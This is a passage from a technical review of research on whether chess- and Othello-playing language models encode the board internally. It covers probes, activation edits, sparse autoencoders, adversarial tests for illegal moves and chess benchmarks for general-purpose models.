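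A more serious objection is that an untrained network scrambles the moves, which may make them harder for a probe to use than the plain move list. Karvonen correctly argues that the board is not a linear function of the input, but this doesn't show how closely a linear function could approximate it. In PGN, "Nf3" records that a knight moved to f3, and a probe that added up such facts might beat 75% by a wide margin. Karvonen doesn't report a probe trained on the move list. In Othello, Li and colleagues acknowledge that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, so only probing for disc color tests the model's computation.

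Results from successive layers partly answer this objection. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines a 12-layer transcript model trained on Lichess games in UCI notation. A linear probe given only the latest token and its place in the sequence classified 78% of squares correctly. Accuracy was 82% after the first layer, 90% after the third and 95% from the sixth to the eighth. A single layer can collect information from all earlier tokens, so the later gains suggest that the network computes the board position in several steps.

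Karvonen's models also built up the board gradually, layer by layer. The 8-layer model reached its best accuracy at layer 6, while the 16-layer model needed 12 layers to reach similar accuracy. Karvonen had thought it more natural for a network to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

The 2026 preprint also tests whether activations depend on the position or on the moves that led to it. It compares the activations at the end of different move sequences that reach the same position. These activations were more similar than those from randomly paired sequences, and the gap widened in deeper layers. This is consistent with the model encoding the position, but sequences that reach the same position usually share many moves, which could also make their activations similar. A stricter test would compare them with sequences that share as many moves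 but end in different positions.

The preprint's probe misclassifies about three squares per board, although the model's moves are legal 99.9% of the time. Either the network stores part of the position in a form that a linear probe can't decode, or it can choose legal moves without an exact record of every square.

### Removing a piece

Karvonen tested the third premise on 5,000 positions. In each, Karvonen identified a piece that the model was about to move, such as White's pawn on c2, and subtracted the direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations:

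x′ = x − α × p

Here x is the list of activations, p is the direction from the probe, and α sets the size of the edit. Karvonen left the model's input move list unchanged, then sampled five moves from the model and checked them against two boards, the actual one and the same board without the pawn.

| Model | Legal on the actual board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
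| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Without the edit, only about 41% of the model's moves were legal on the board with the piece removed, mostly because it kept moving that piece. The edit raised the legal share to more than 90%.

The main objection is that a high score on this test doesn't require an encoded board. If the subtraction merely lowered the probability of moving the c2 pawn, the model would move something else, and nearly every such move would also be legal without the pawn.

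The results for the actual board show that suppression isn't the whole explanation. In the larger model, 92.0% of moves were legal on the edited board but only 85.4% on the actual one, so at least 6.6% (about 1,650 of the 25,000 moves sampled) were legal only with the piece removed. For the smaller model, the figure is at least 8.6%. Karvonen gives the example of a queen moving from d3 to c2, where the deleted pawn still stood in the actual game. Unedited models almost never make such moves. These errors also bear on Harding's condition that a representation can be wrong, because the model breaks the rules of the real game in the way a false board would lead it to.

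The Othello test is stricter in this respect. Flipping a disc makes some moves legal and others illegal. The researchers compare the model's predictions with the full list of legal moves, so an edit that only suppressed one move would fail.

Karvonen's edits had side effects. In the c2 example, the edit was meant to remove only one pawn, but the probe's readings of the other pawns also became less distinct. Success also depended on the size of the edit. When Karvonen tried a range of sizes for every position and counted a success if any worked, the success rate rose to about 98%. This is an upper limit, because it relies on knowing which moves are legal.

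An edit's success also depends on the layer. Editing a single layer of the smaller model gave a success rate of 7.7% at the first layer, 85.5% at the fifth and 42.5% at the eighth. The rate without any edit was 41.0%, so editing the first layer made play far worse, and by the eighth it was too late for an edit to change the move.

Even successful edits don't show that every move depends on the encoded board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of an Othello game, the network's legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the first one where the whole board could be read. Toward the end, nearly every empty square may be a legal move, so a simpler rule could be enough. Editing the board in these late positions still worked, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may use both a shortcut and the board, perhaps by refining an early guess in later layers.

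### Changing the estimate of player skill

Strong and weak human players choose different moves, so a model that predicts the next move can benefit from estimating how good the players are. The PGN text in Karvonen's experiments contained only moves, but Lichess also records each player's rating, which can serve as a label for a probe.

Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network. Most ratings in the data lie between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor method would have a fairly small error. Karvonen therefore used a probe to separate players below 1550 from those above 2050. Its accuracy was about 90%, against about 70% for untrained networks. The probe worked best at the final layer, whereas the board was easiest to read in earlier layers. Skill probes on untrained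 networks also improved with depth, which remains unexplained.

To change the skill estimate, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 games between weak ones, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one. Adding the resulting direction to the activations should make the model continue as stronger players would, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The table gives the score against the weakest level of Stockfish over 5,000 games. In half of the tests, the game started after 20 random moves.

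| Model and start | No edit | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Worse play is weak evidence that a model represents skill, because almost any damage to a network makes it play worse. Karvonen limited this problem by checking that more than 98% of moves stayed legal. Damage is a harder explanation to support for the improvement after random openings, where the larger model's score rose by a factor of 2.6.

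A likely reason is that the random moves resemble beginners' play, and the model continues in the same style. The skill probe placed 99.4% of 4,000 such games in the weaker group. The edit then restored some of the strength the model already had. After a normal start there was much less to restore, and the larger model gained only 2.7 points. That gain is roughly three times the standard error for that many games, but Karvonen reports the best of several settings, so the true gain may be smaller.

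This result matters for any test of what a transcript model knows, because a weak move may reflect the model's estimate of the players' skill rather than the limit of its own.

### Features found without labels

Probes only look for what a researcher has labeled. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations into parts without being told what the parts should mean. It is a small network that approximates the activations x as a sum of learned directions:

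x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is called a feature, b is a constant, and the number f(x) measures how strongly a feature is active. The autoencoder has many more features than the model has activations per layer, but its training penalizes activity, so only a few are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will then stand for one understandable thing.

Nobody has a complete list of the features an autoencoder should find for ordinary text, but such a list is easy to write for chess. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used 768 facts about the board, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. They trained more than 500 autoencoders on the activations of a chess model from Karvonen's earlier study and about as many on those of Othello-GPT, and scored them in two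 ways.

Coverage measures whether single features match single facts. For each fact g, the researchers treated every feature as a yes-or-no test, counted it as "on" above a threshold t, and kept the best F1 score:

coverage = average over all facts g of the highest F1 score that any feature reaches for g.

Board reconstruction measures how well all the features together describe the position. Using 1,000 games, the researchers identified the features that were right at least 95% of the time when they signaled a particular fact about the board. On 1,000 other games, they placed a piece on a square whenever one of these features signaled it, then calculated the F1 score of the resulting board. Empty squares did not count, so leaving the board blank did not raise an autoencoder's score.

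A feature can be useful for reconstruction and still score poorly on coverage. For example, a feature might be active only when White's king is on g1 and a white rook is on f1. Its precision is 1, because the rook is always there when the feature is active, but it misses positions with a rook on f1 and the king elsewhere. If it finds 40% of the rooks on f1, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 score is 0.57. Other features can identify the rooks it misses when the researchers reconstruct the board.

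| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The reconstruction score of 0.85 supports the first premise in a way that a probe can't, because the features were learned without board labels, and the labels were used only to identify them afterwards. The pieces are therefore a substantial part of what the activations encode. The score of 0.01 for an untrained model also gives a much clearer contrast than the 75% that linear probes reach on untrained networks, although the two measures are not on the same scale.

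Some features matched chess concepts. One was active when a rook threatened the queen, wherever the two pieces stood, and another signaled moves that answer a check by creating a pin. Many other features reflected trivial facts about the text, such as the presence of a certain token. Autoencoders recovered less of the board than linear probes did. Both measures cover only the facts that the researchers thought to list.

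### Where editing fails

The 2026 preprint compares linear probes and autoencoders as ways to change a model's moves. The researchers took positions from roughly the first nine moves of a game, found the square to which the model gave the highest probability, and removed the piece on that square from the encoded board. They kept every edit the same size relative to the activations, because much smaller edits had no effect and much larger ones made the model output nonsense.

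The researchers added up the probability of every next token that could belong to a legal move, rather than sampling moves. The unedited model gave 99.7% of its probability to tokens that were legal on the actual board and 41.0% to tokens that were legal on the board without the piece. Most of the remaining 59% went to moves of the removed piece.

Edits with linear probes raised the share on the altered board to 88.8%. As a control, the researchers added random changes of exactly the same size. The model's top choice stayed the same in 98.75% of cases with these random changes, but in only 0.05% with the probe's direction. The effect therefore depends on the edit's direction, and general disturbance can't explain it. The objection about suppressing a single move still applies, since a model that only avoided the chosen square would also score well.

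In one example in the preprint, the researchers added pieces as well as removing them. After e2e4 d7d5, the model gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the pawn on d5. The researchers then edited four squares at once, so that Black's pawns appeared to stand on d7 and e5, as they would after the reply e7e5. White's pawn on e4 has no legal move in that position. After the edit, the model gave 76% to moving the pawn on d2 and almost nothing to moving the one on e4. This is a single example, and the researchers chose it.

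Edits based on autoencoders failed. The researchers used autoencoders with 12,288 features each, about 14 of which were active at a time on average. In one method, they trained a linear probe on the features and translated its weights back into a direction for the original activations. In the other, they compared average features for positions with and without a given piece. Both methods left about 41% of the probability on legal tokens, almost exactly the same as with no edit, and the difference was statistically detectable but far too small to matter.

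Poor readings of the board may be part of the reason. Probes trained on autoencoder features got at most 88% of squares right, compared with 95% for probes trained on the original activations. At the first layer, they did slightly worse than the probe given only the latest token. The researchers suspect that the autoencoder combines unrelated facts about a position whenever this helps it reproduce the activations with few features. Other training methods or edit sizes might work better, so the preprint doesn't rule out using autoencoders for editing.

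Adding the model's own activations from six tokens later in the same game failed in a different way. This should have moved the model toward the later position, but the model gave 55% of its probability to tokens that were legal on the current board and 62% to tokens that were legal on the later one. These activations contain much more than the position, and adding all of it disrupted the model's play.

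Linear edits worked worst for black queens on White's first row, particularly on a1. Black's pawns promote on that row, and the researchers suggest that the model's trouble predicting the rare promotion tokens caused the weakness.

Probes read the board most accurately around layers 7 and 8, but edits to the board worked best between layers 3 and 7 and became less effective after that. The researchers' explanation is that an early edit comes before the network has computed the piece's position, and a late one comes after other parts of the network have already used that information. An edit may therefore fail at a layer where the board is easy to read because it came too late. *Exploring the Limits of Probes* warns against using a probe's accuracy to predict how well an edit will work.

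### General-purpose models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have probed a general-purpose model for an internal representation of the chess board. The direct evidence comes from small models trained on game transcripts.

The nearest experiment is in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, where Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves. They conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy on a measure that doesn't rely on labeled boards, and that the models' board features were very similar. This shows that the finding isn't limited to one small network. But the models were trained specifically on Othello, so the result doesn't show what a chat assistant learns about a chessboard from the games scattered through its training text.

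General-purpose models may be less likely than transcript models to represent an exact board. Millière and Buckner argue that a language model will build an internal model of some part of the world only if its training text contains enough information and if doing so improves its predictions enough to justify the resources it uses. Every prediction a transcript model makes depends on the chess position, but chess is a tiny part of a general-purpose model's training text, and approximate rules may reduce that model's errors almost as much as an exact board would.

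Limited access to models is another obstacle. In 2024, Millière and Buckner wrote that evidence from interventions on the most capable models, such as GPT-4, was sorely lacking, partly because developers don't release the weights. Researchers could still run Karvonen's experiment on a general-purpose model with published weights. They would have to read the activations before the model writes anything about the position, because once it has written out the board, it can copy the board from its own text.

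## Whether the learned board holds in unusual games

Most chess experiments with probes and edits used ordinary human games. They support the claim that a transcript model encodes the board, but they don't show whether it has a world model, meaning an internal representation of the position and rules that gives correct answers for any legal game. The model could instead have learned a collection of local rules that each work in the games people usually play.

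White may castle kingside only if the king and the kingside rook have never moved, the squares between them are empty, and the king does not start on, cross or reach an attacked square. A model might instead follow the cruder rule that White can castle kingside once the bishop and knight have left f1 and g1. Players seldom move the king early and then put it back, so this rule usually gives the right answer, and a model that relied on it would score well on human games.

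Average accuracy on ordinary games can't distinguish a world model from such rules, because these games rarely contain positions where the two would predict different moves. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example based on Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is legal if the chosen column still has room. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 stores nothing about the board, but on a grid with 1,000 rows it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

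### Two histories, one position

Vafa and colleagues derive better tests from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. Its main idea is that two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both.

In chess, a transposition occurs when different move orders reach the same position. For example, d2d4 e7e6 c2c4 g8f6 and c2c4 e7e6 d2d4 g8f6 produce identical FEN strings. A language model with a world model should allow the same continuations after both sequences, and the compression test checks whether it does.

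The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states. For example, e2e4 e7e5 and e2e4 e7e5 e1e2 g8f6 e2e1 f6g8 leave the pieces on the same squares with White to move, but in the longer game White's king has moved and can no longer castle. The bishop and knight still block castling, so the two positions have the same legal moves, and a test of the next move can't tell them apart. The continuation g1f3 b8c6 f1c4 f8c5 e1g1 distinguishes them because its last move, castling, is legal only in the shorter game.

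To score a model, Vafa and colleagues compare two sets of continuations. The true boundary contains the shortest continuations that are legal after the first history but not after the second. The model's boundary is defined the same way, except that a continuation counts as legal if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%.

- Distinction recall is the share of the true boundary that the model also allows after the first history only.
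- Distinction precision is the share of the model's boundary that is really legal after the first history only.
- In the compression test, the true boundary is empty. A pair of histories scores 0 if any of 30 sampled continuations is allowed after one history but not after the other, and 1 otherwise.

They tested Othello, not chess, using two models from Li and colleagues, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games. They also tested both models with detours, in which they replaced some of a model's moves with random legal ones and checked whether it could still complete the game legally.

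| Othello model trained on | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games, no detours | Legal games, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

The compression test, on which the model scored zero, is stricter than it looks. A model of expert play should give bad moves very low probabilities, and the 1% threshold treats these moves as forbidden even when they are legal. Two histories that reach the same board can also suggest players of different skill, which is a good reason to predict different moves. The detour results don't have these problems, since they depend only on whether the model's moves are legal. Replacing 1% of moves cut the championship model's share of legal games to 66%.

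Vafa and colleagues also trained models on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. In the model trained on random routes, a probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time, but the compression score was only 0.50. A probe can therefore read the state almost perfectly from a model that treats equivalent histories differently.

### Chess games chosen to cause errors

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, apply a related idea to chess. They ask whether a model is sound, meaning that it never predicts an illegal move after any legal sequence. If W(s) is the set of legal continuations after the sequence s, and m(s) is the model's choice, then a sound model satisfies

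m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s after which the game is not over.

Soundness is a weaker requirement than passing all of Vafa and colleagues' tests. A sound model can omit many legal moves as long as it never outputs an illegal one. A single illegal move disproves soundness, but failing to find one doesn't prove it.

To find counterexamples, Balogh and Jelasity had a program play White against the model. The program, which they call an adversary, always makes legal moves. For each move available to it, it looks up the probabilities that the model would give to Black's illegal replies, and it plays the move that makes one of them most likely:

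a* = the legal move a that maximizes the highest M(b | s, a) among all illegal replies b.

Here M(b | s, a) is the probability the model assigns to reply b after sequence s and move a. The adversary succeeds if the model makes an invalid prediction later in the game.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each, one for each pairing of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets consisted of random legal games. The other three contained, respectively, 500,000 games from Millionbase, 8 million games between Stockfish and engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. They excluded games longer than 150 half-moves.

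One of the four training objectives was ordinary next-token prediction. Another trained the model to give equal probability to every legal token, which teaches the rules more directly. The other two each combined one of these objectives with a linear board probe trained together with the model. Only the models trained on next-token prediction alone are transcript models in the strict sense.

Each test consisted of 1,000 games that began with the first ten half-moves of a training game. The table shows the results for the models trained only to predict the next token. Its last column shows results for a variant of the adversary that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of using only the highest.

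| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Games failed against random moves | Games failed against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100.0% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100.0% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

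None of the models is sound. The adversary made the Lichess model fail in almost half of the games. If the model's errors were independent and as frequent as in ordinary games, it would fail in about 5% of games in which it made 35 moves. When Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with the LLaMA design instead of GPT-2, the original adversary succeeded against the Lichess model in 65.9% of games, so the result doesn't depend on the GPT-2 design.

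The models trained on human and engine games at first seem more robust than those trained on random games, the reverse of the Othello result. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was because these models choose good moves and so keep the game close to their training data. To test this, they started games with random legal moves. The original adversary succeeded against the Lichess model in 38–39% of games after normal openings, 66.7% after 20 random half-moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. The success rate of an opponent that played random moves also rose, from 10.7% to 49.5% after the longest random opening.

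Game length also affects these comparisons. Against random moves, games with the Lichess model lasted 50 half-moves on average, compared with 107 for the model trained on 10 million random games. A model that plays well can checkmate a random opponent quickly, which leaves it fewer chances to make an illegal move. Because the failure rates are per game, they can't rank the models by errors per move.

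The models trained to give equal probability to all legal moves show the same effect more strongly. On the Lichess data, such a model failed in 91.4% of games against random moves, but those games lasted 132 half-moves on average. Many of these models abruptly became unreliable once a game passed the 150 half-moves allowed in training. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models don't use an abstract board representation, since the rules don't change with the length of the game.

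Besides illegal moves, Balogh and Jelasity count it as a failure when a model predicts the end-of-game token before the game is over. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the original adversary succeeded in 97.2% of games. Illegal moves accounted for 44.5 percentage points and false endings for 50.2. In most other cases, illegal moves were the main cause of failure.

### Does the model use the board that a probe reads?

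Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the board that a linear probe reads causally affects the model's next move. They concluded that in most of their models it does not.

One test used an adversary that chose moves to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. The probe made more errors, but the Lichess model failed in only about 6% of games, fewer than against random moves. If the model relied on the board that the probe reads, the adversary should have caused more illegal moves.

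Training the probe together with the model gave a similar result. It raised the probe's accuracy on the Lichess data from 97% to almost 100%, but the original adversary still succeeded in about 35% of games. After 60 random half-moves, the jointly trained model failed less often against every opponent, for example in 34% of games instead of 50% against an opponent playing random moves. Balogh and Jelasity call the benefit of joint training negligible, which is a little too strong for these unusual positions.

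Most of the illegal moves that the Lichess model made while the adversary was misleading the probe were also illegal on the board that the probe read. Only 19% would have been legal on that board.

The last test compared two gradients at the network's final layer, one for the probe's error and one for the next-token error. Each gradient shows how a small change in the activations would affect that error. The two were almost perpendicular in every model, with an average cosine distance between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means perpendicular. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the two tasks use separate parts of the activations.

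These results seem to contradict Karvonen's interventions, in which removing a piece from the encoded board changed the model's moves. The most likely explanation is that the two studies examined different layers. Karvonen's edits worked best in the middle layers and hardly at all at the final layer, where Balogh and Jelasity applied their probes. The network has probably already used the board by then. The perpendicular gradients are also weaker evidence than they seem, because two unrelated directions in a space of 768 activations are nearly always close to perpendicular, and the test doesn't measure what earlier layers used.

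A model can also make an illegal move when its board is correct, for example by overlooking a pin. The probe's board would then rule out the move, as it did in 81% of the cases above, even though the model had used the board. Balogh and Jelasity's classification of errors fits this explanation. Moving from an empty square or moving an opponent's piece clearly points to a wrong board. But the most frequent errors included choosing a piece that couldn't move and making moves such as jumping over another piece. These errors can result from either a wrong board or a misapplied rule.

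The studies also differ in that Karvonen measured an average effect in ordinary positions, while Balogh and Jelasity used an adversary to look for the worst case. A model that used its encoded board in most positions but fell back on common move patterns in others would pass Karvonen's test and fail Balogh and Jelasity's.

Balogh and Jelasity did not edit any activations, so their evidence on causation is indirect. A more direct experiment would be to read the board from the middle layers in positions where the adversary provokes an illegal move. If that board is wrong, researchers could correct it and see whether the move becomes legal. If it is already right, the error must come from how the network gets from the board to the move.

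### Extra queens and shuffled pieces

A network that is given the board doesn't have to track the position, so its errors in unusual positions show more directly how well it has learned the rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained such a network with 270 million parameters. It receives a FEN string and predicts, without searching, the move Stockfish would choose. They filtered a training set of about 528 million positions to remove all those in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same color. They then tested the network on these positions and on others it could not have seen.

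| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than at the start | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same color | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network still played mostly legal moves, even on a board full of knights, but the quality of its moves fell much more than their legality. The last column exaggerates this difference, because in a position with many good moves the network can choose a good one that differs from Stockfish's. On puzzles with only one good move, which allow a fairer comparison, the network matched Stockfish in 70.5% of ordinary puzzles and 67.7% of those with unusual material.

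The network could make mostly legal moves in these positions using only local rules, since a rule for how a knight moves from f3 works equally well with two knights or ten. Pins are more informative because they involve several pieces at once. Among the unusual puzzles, 342 positions contained a pinned piece, and the network illegally moved it in four of them, its only illegal moves in that set. It had therefore learned to handle most pins, including in positions with combinations of pieces missing from its training data.

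Playing whole games tests strategy as well as knowledge of the rules. Chess960 (Fischer Random Chess) shuffles the pieces on the back rank, with Black's arrangement mirroring White's. The bishops must start on opposite colors and the king between the rooks. The game is otherwise essentially ordinary chess, but memorized openings no longer help.

Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In ordinary chess, it finished third of six, 341 rating points ahead of the weakest version. In Chess960, it finished fifth, and its lead over the same version shrank to 117 points. Its moves were legal 99.92% of the time in ordinary chess and 99.36% in Chess960, so illegal moves explain little of the decline.

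*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports a larger drop for a smaller network, which has 9 million parameters and takes the board as input. The network had a Lichess blitz rating of 2054 in ordinary chess but 1539 in Chess960 games against bots. The two games have separate rating pools, so the 515-point difference is only a rough measure of lost strength.

Horde changes the game more drastically. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network finished last in its Horde tournament, but about 96% of its moves were legal. It won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White.

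A loss of strength doesn't show what changed inside the network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for six strategic concepts in the activations of the 270-million-parameter network from the *Amortized Planning* study. The concepts included control of the center and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away). For ordinary chess, the researchers used a published collection of 1,500 labeled positions. For Chess960, experts rated above 2200 labeled 240 new positions, 40 for each concept.

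Lomasov and colleagues trained three kinds of probe on the ordinary positions and tested them on both sets. With the best kind of probe, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% for center control. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 10–20%, but across all six concepts and three kinds of probe it ranged from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averaged 7.6.

They conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because the probes weren't trained on Chess960 positions and may have learned features specific to ordinary positions. The network could encode center control equally well in both games, but in slightly different directions. The two sets of positions also had different annotators.

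Concept recognition also fell from about 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% at layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift toward "alien" representations. A simpler explanation is that the early layers are close to the input board, so a probe can work out part of the answer from it, while the later layers are devoted to choosing the move.

### Recalled answers and fresh reasoning

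General-purpose models raise a similar question because their training data may include the exact position they are asked about, along with a discussion of the best move. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) addresses this problem directly, and *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) tests the brittleness of language models trained on chess.

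The basic method is to compare positions that are common in published games with positions that a model is unlikely to have seen. One way to produce unfamiliar positions is to use random openings, as the research group Epoch AI does in its chess puzzles. But unfamiliar positions can also be harder or have fewer good moves, as results from Mészáros and colleagues illustrate. A drop in accuracy is therefore evidence of recall only if the two sets are otherwise equally difficult. It also helps to measure the legality of moves separately, because the same rules apply in both sets.

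Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap between correct answers and coherent reasoning when they tested general-purpose models on seating puzzles instead of chess. Each puzzle gave clues about where three people sit. When the clues determined the full seating plan, GPT-4 answered every question correctly. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, which measures whether a model treats equivalent sets of clues the same way, because it often judged a new statement possible after one set and impossible after an equivalent set. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the score doesn't describe current models.

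### The comparison with human players

People also rely on familiar patterns, so a model that plays worse in strange positions doesn't necessarily lack understanding. The Lichess results from Mészáros and colleagues give this view some support. Their network was rated higher than 48.5% of players in ordinary chess and 42.9% in Chess960, a much smaller decline than in the tournaments against Stockfish. The researchers suggest that human opponents also lose the benefit of memorized openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games. This remains a hypothesis because they couldn't control who played against the network, and some of its opponents were bots.

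The reply works for weaker moves in Chess960 but is less convincing for illegal ones, since a person who knows how the pieces move can apply the same rules to a shuffled board and take extra time to check for a pin. A board-input network that moves a pinned piece breaks a rule even though it has the whole position as input.

The fair comparison for transcript models is a blindfold player, who hears only the moves and has to remember the board. Such a player would also lose track of pieces in a long game of random moves, so some of the failures that Balogh and Jelasity provoked may reflect the difficulty of the task. But that difficulty would not explain errors that occur specifically just after the 150th half-move.

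## Knowing the rules and applying them

Suppose White's king and kingside rook have never moved, f1 and g1 are empty, and a black bishop on a6 attacks f1 along an open diagonal. A general-purpose model outputs e1g1, kingside castling, which is illegal because the king would cross an attacked square. The model may not have learned that part of the rule, or it may have learned the rule but track the bishop's position incorrectly. Without the bishop, castling would be legal but could still be a blunder, for example if Black could then take White's queen. And if the model outputs "White castles" to a program that only accepts UCI moves, the program records an error caused by the notation rather than the choice of move.

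Each of these causes needs its own test:

| Cause of the bad or illegal move | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the rule | Supply the position and a list of the pieces, then ask a question that a single rule answers |
| It has lost or misread the position | Ask where the pieces are, or compare its answers with and without this information |
| It chooses badly among legal moves | Supply the position and the legal moves, then grade the choice with an engine |
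| It fails the answer format | Count unreadable answers separately, or let the model pick from a fixed set of answers |

No single test perfectly isolates one ability. For example, a model given a correct list of legal moves can still choose badly because it has lost track of where a bishop is. The best evidence usually comes from comparing two conditions that differ in one piece of information.

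### From piece lists to commentary

Wen and colleagues' 3,500 questions fall into five categories, in the order people usually learn chess. Every question gives the position as a FEN string, so only the few questions about updating a position require state tracking.

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1,100 | List all legal moves of the piece on a given square |
| Motifs | 600 | Find every piece that is pinned to its king |
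| Short Tactics | 900 | Find the best move in a Lichess puzzle |
| Position Judgment | 500 | Choose the engine's evaluation from −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400 centipawns |
| Semantic | 400 | Choose which of four human comments fits the position and the move just played |

Wen and colleagues tested 15 models in October 2025, some both with and without a chain of thought, for 23 runs in all. Only four runs scored above 50%. GPT-5 with a chain of thought did best, at 79.3%. It answered 97% of the structural questions correctly but only 40% of those on position judgment, where guessing would give 20%. The average score across all runs was lowest on short tactics, at 17.4%.

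These percentages can't be compared directly. A guess is right a fifth of the time in position judgment and a quarter of the time in the semantic category, but hardly ever when the model has to name one move out of thirty. The structural questions are also scored strictly, and a list of legal moves counts as wrong if a single move is missing. A model that independently found each of 30 legal moves 98% of the time would produce a complete list only 55% of the time. A model can therefore know the rules well and still get a low structural score, while GPT-5's 97% is strong evidence that it knew the rules and could read the position. Its weaknesses were mostly in calculation and judgment.

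Even GPT-5 sometimes misread the board. One question asked for skewers, in which a piece attacks a more valuable piece with a less valuable one behind it. Black's queen on f7 attacked a knight on g6, with a pawn behind it on h5. GPT-5 placed the knight on f6, one square to the left, and reported a skewer along the wrong line. It explained correctly what a skewer is, so its mistake was in reading the position.

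A different kind of mistake appears in a puzzle where Black should play a knight from d7 to f6. GPT-5 rejected this move because White's queen on h4 would later capture Black's queen on d8. But the knight on f6 would block the diagonal between the two queens. The model had listed the pieces correctly at the start but failed to update their positions as it calculated. Wen and colleagues also found cases where GPT-5 analyzed a position sensibly but gave the wrong final move, and others where it wrongly concluded that no answer existed.

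To measure how much misreading the FEN string lowered scores, they added a plain list of the pieces and their squares to each prompt. The FEN string already contains this information, so a model that read it perfectly would gain nothing. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. The list is itself the answer to one hundred of the questions, but those could account for at most 2.9 points of either gain. Part of these two older models' apparent weakness at chess was therefore trouble reading the notation.

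### Whole games against a random mover

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play complete games. The model usually plays Black, and every turn starts a new conversation with no record of earlier moves. The model can request a text diagram of the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move in UCI notation. It loses if it gives three invalid replies in a row or uses ten exchanges without moving. Games that last 100 moves by each side count as draws.

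The opponent picks a legal move at random. Beating it takes very little skill, but the model has to follow the instructions dozens of times in a row. Kolasani and colleagues calculate the score as

score = 0.5 + (wins − losses) / (2 × games),

which is the usual share of points.

They divided the models into reasoning models, which their developers train to produce a chain of thought before answering, and other models. Among the 44 models with a score above zero, the averages over 30 games each were:

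| How games ended | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkmated its opponent | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Opponent checkmated the model | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Model broke the instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |

Another 35 models scored zero because they broke the instructions in every game. OpenAI's o3, at its medium reasoning setting, was the only model that won all 30 games.

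The models without reasoning training hardly ever lost to the random mover by checkmate. They lost because they broke the instructions, either by sending unreadable replies or by repeatedly making illegal moves. In a separate count of individual mistakes, 62.1% were replies in which the program could find no valid action, and 37.9% were illegal moves, some of them made right after the model had received the full list of legal moves.

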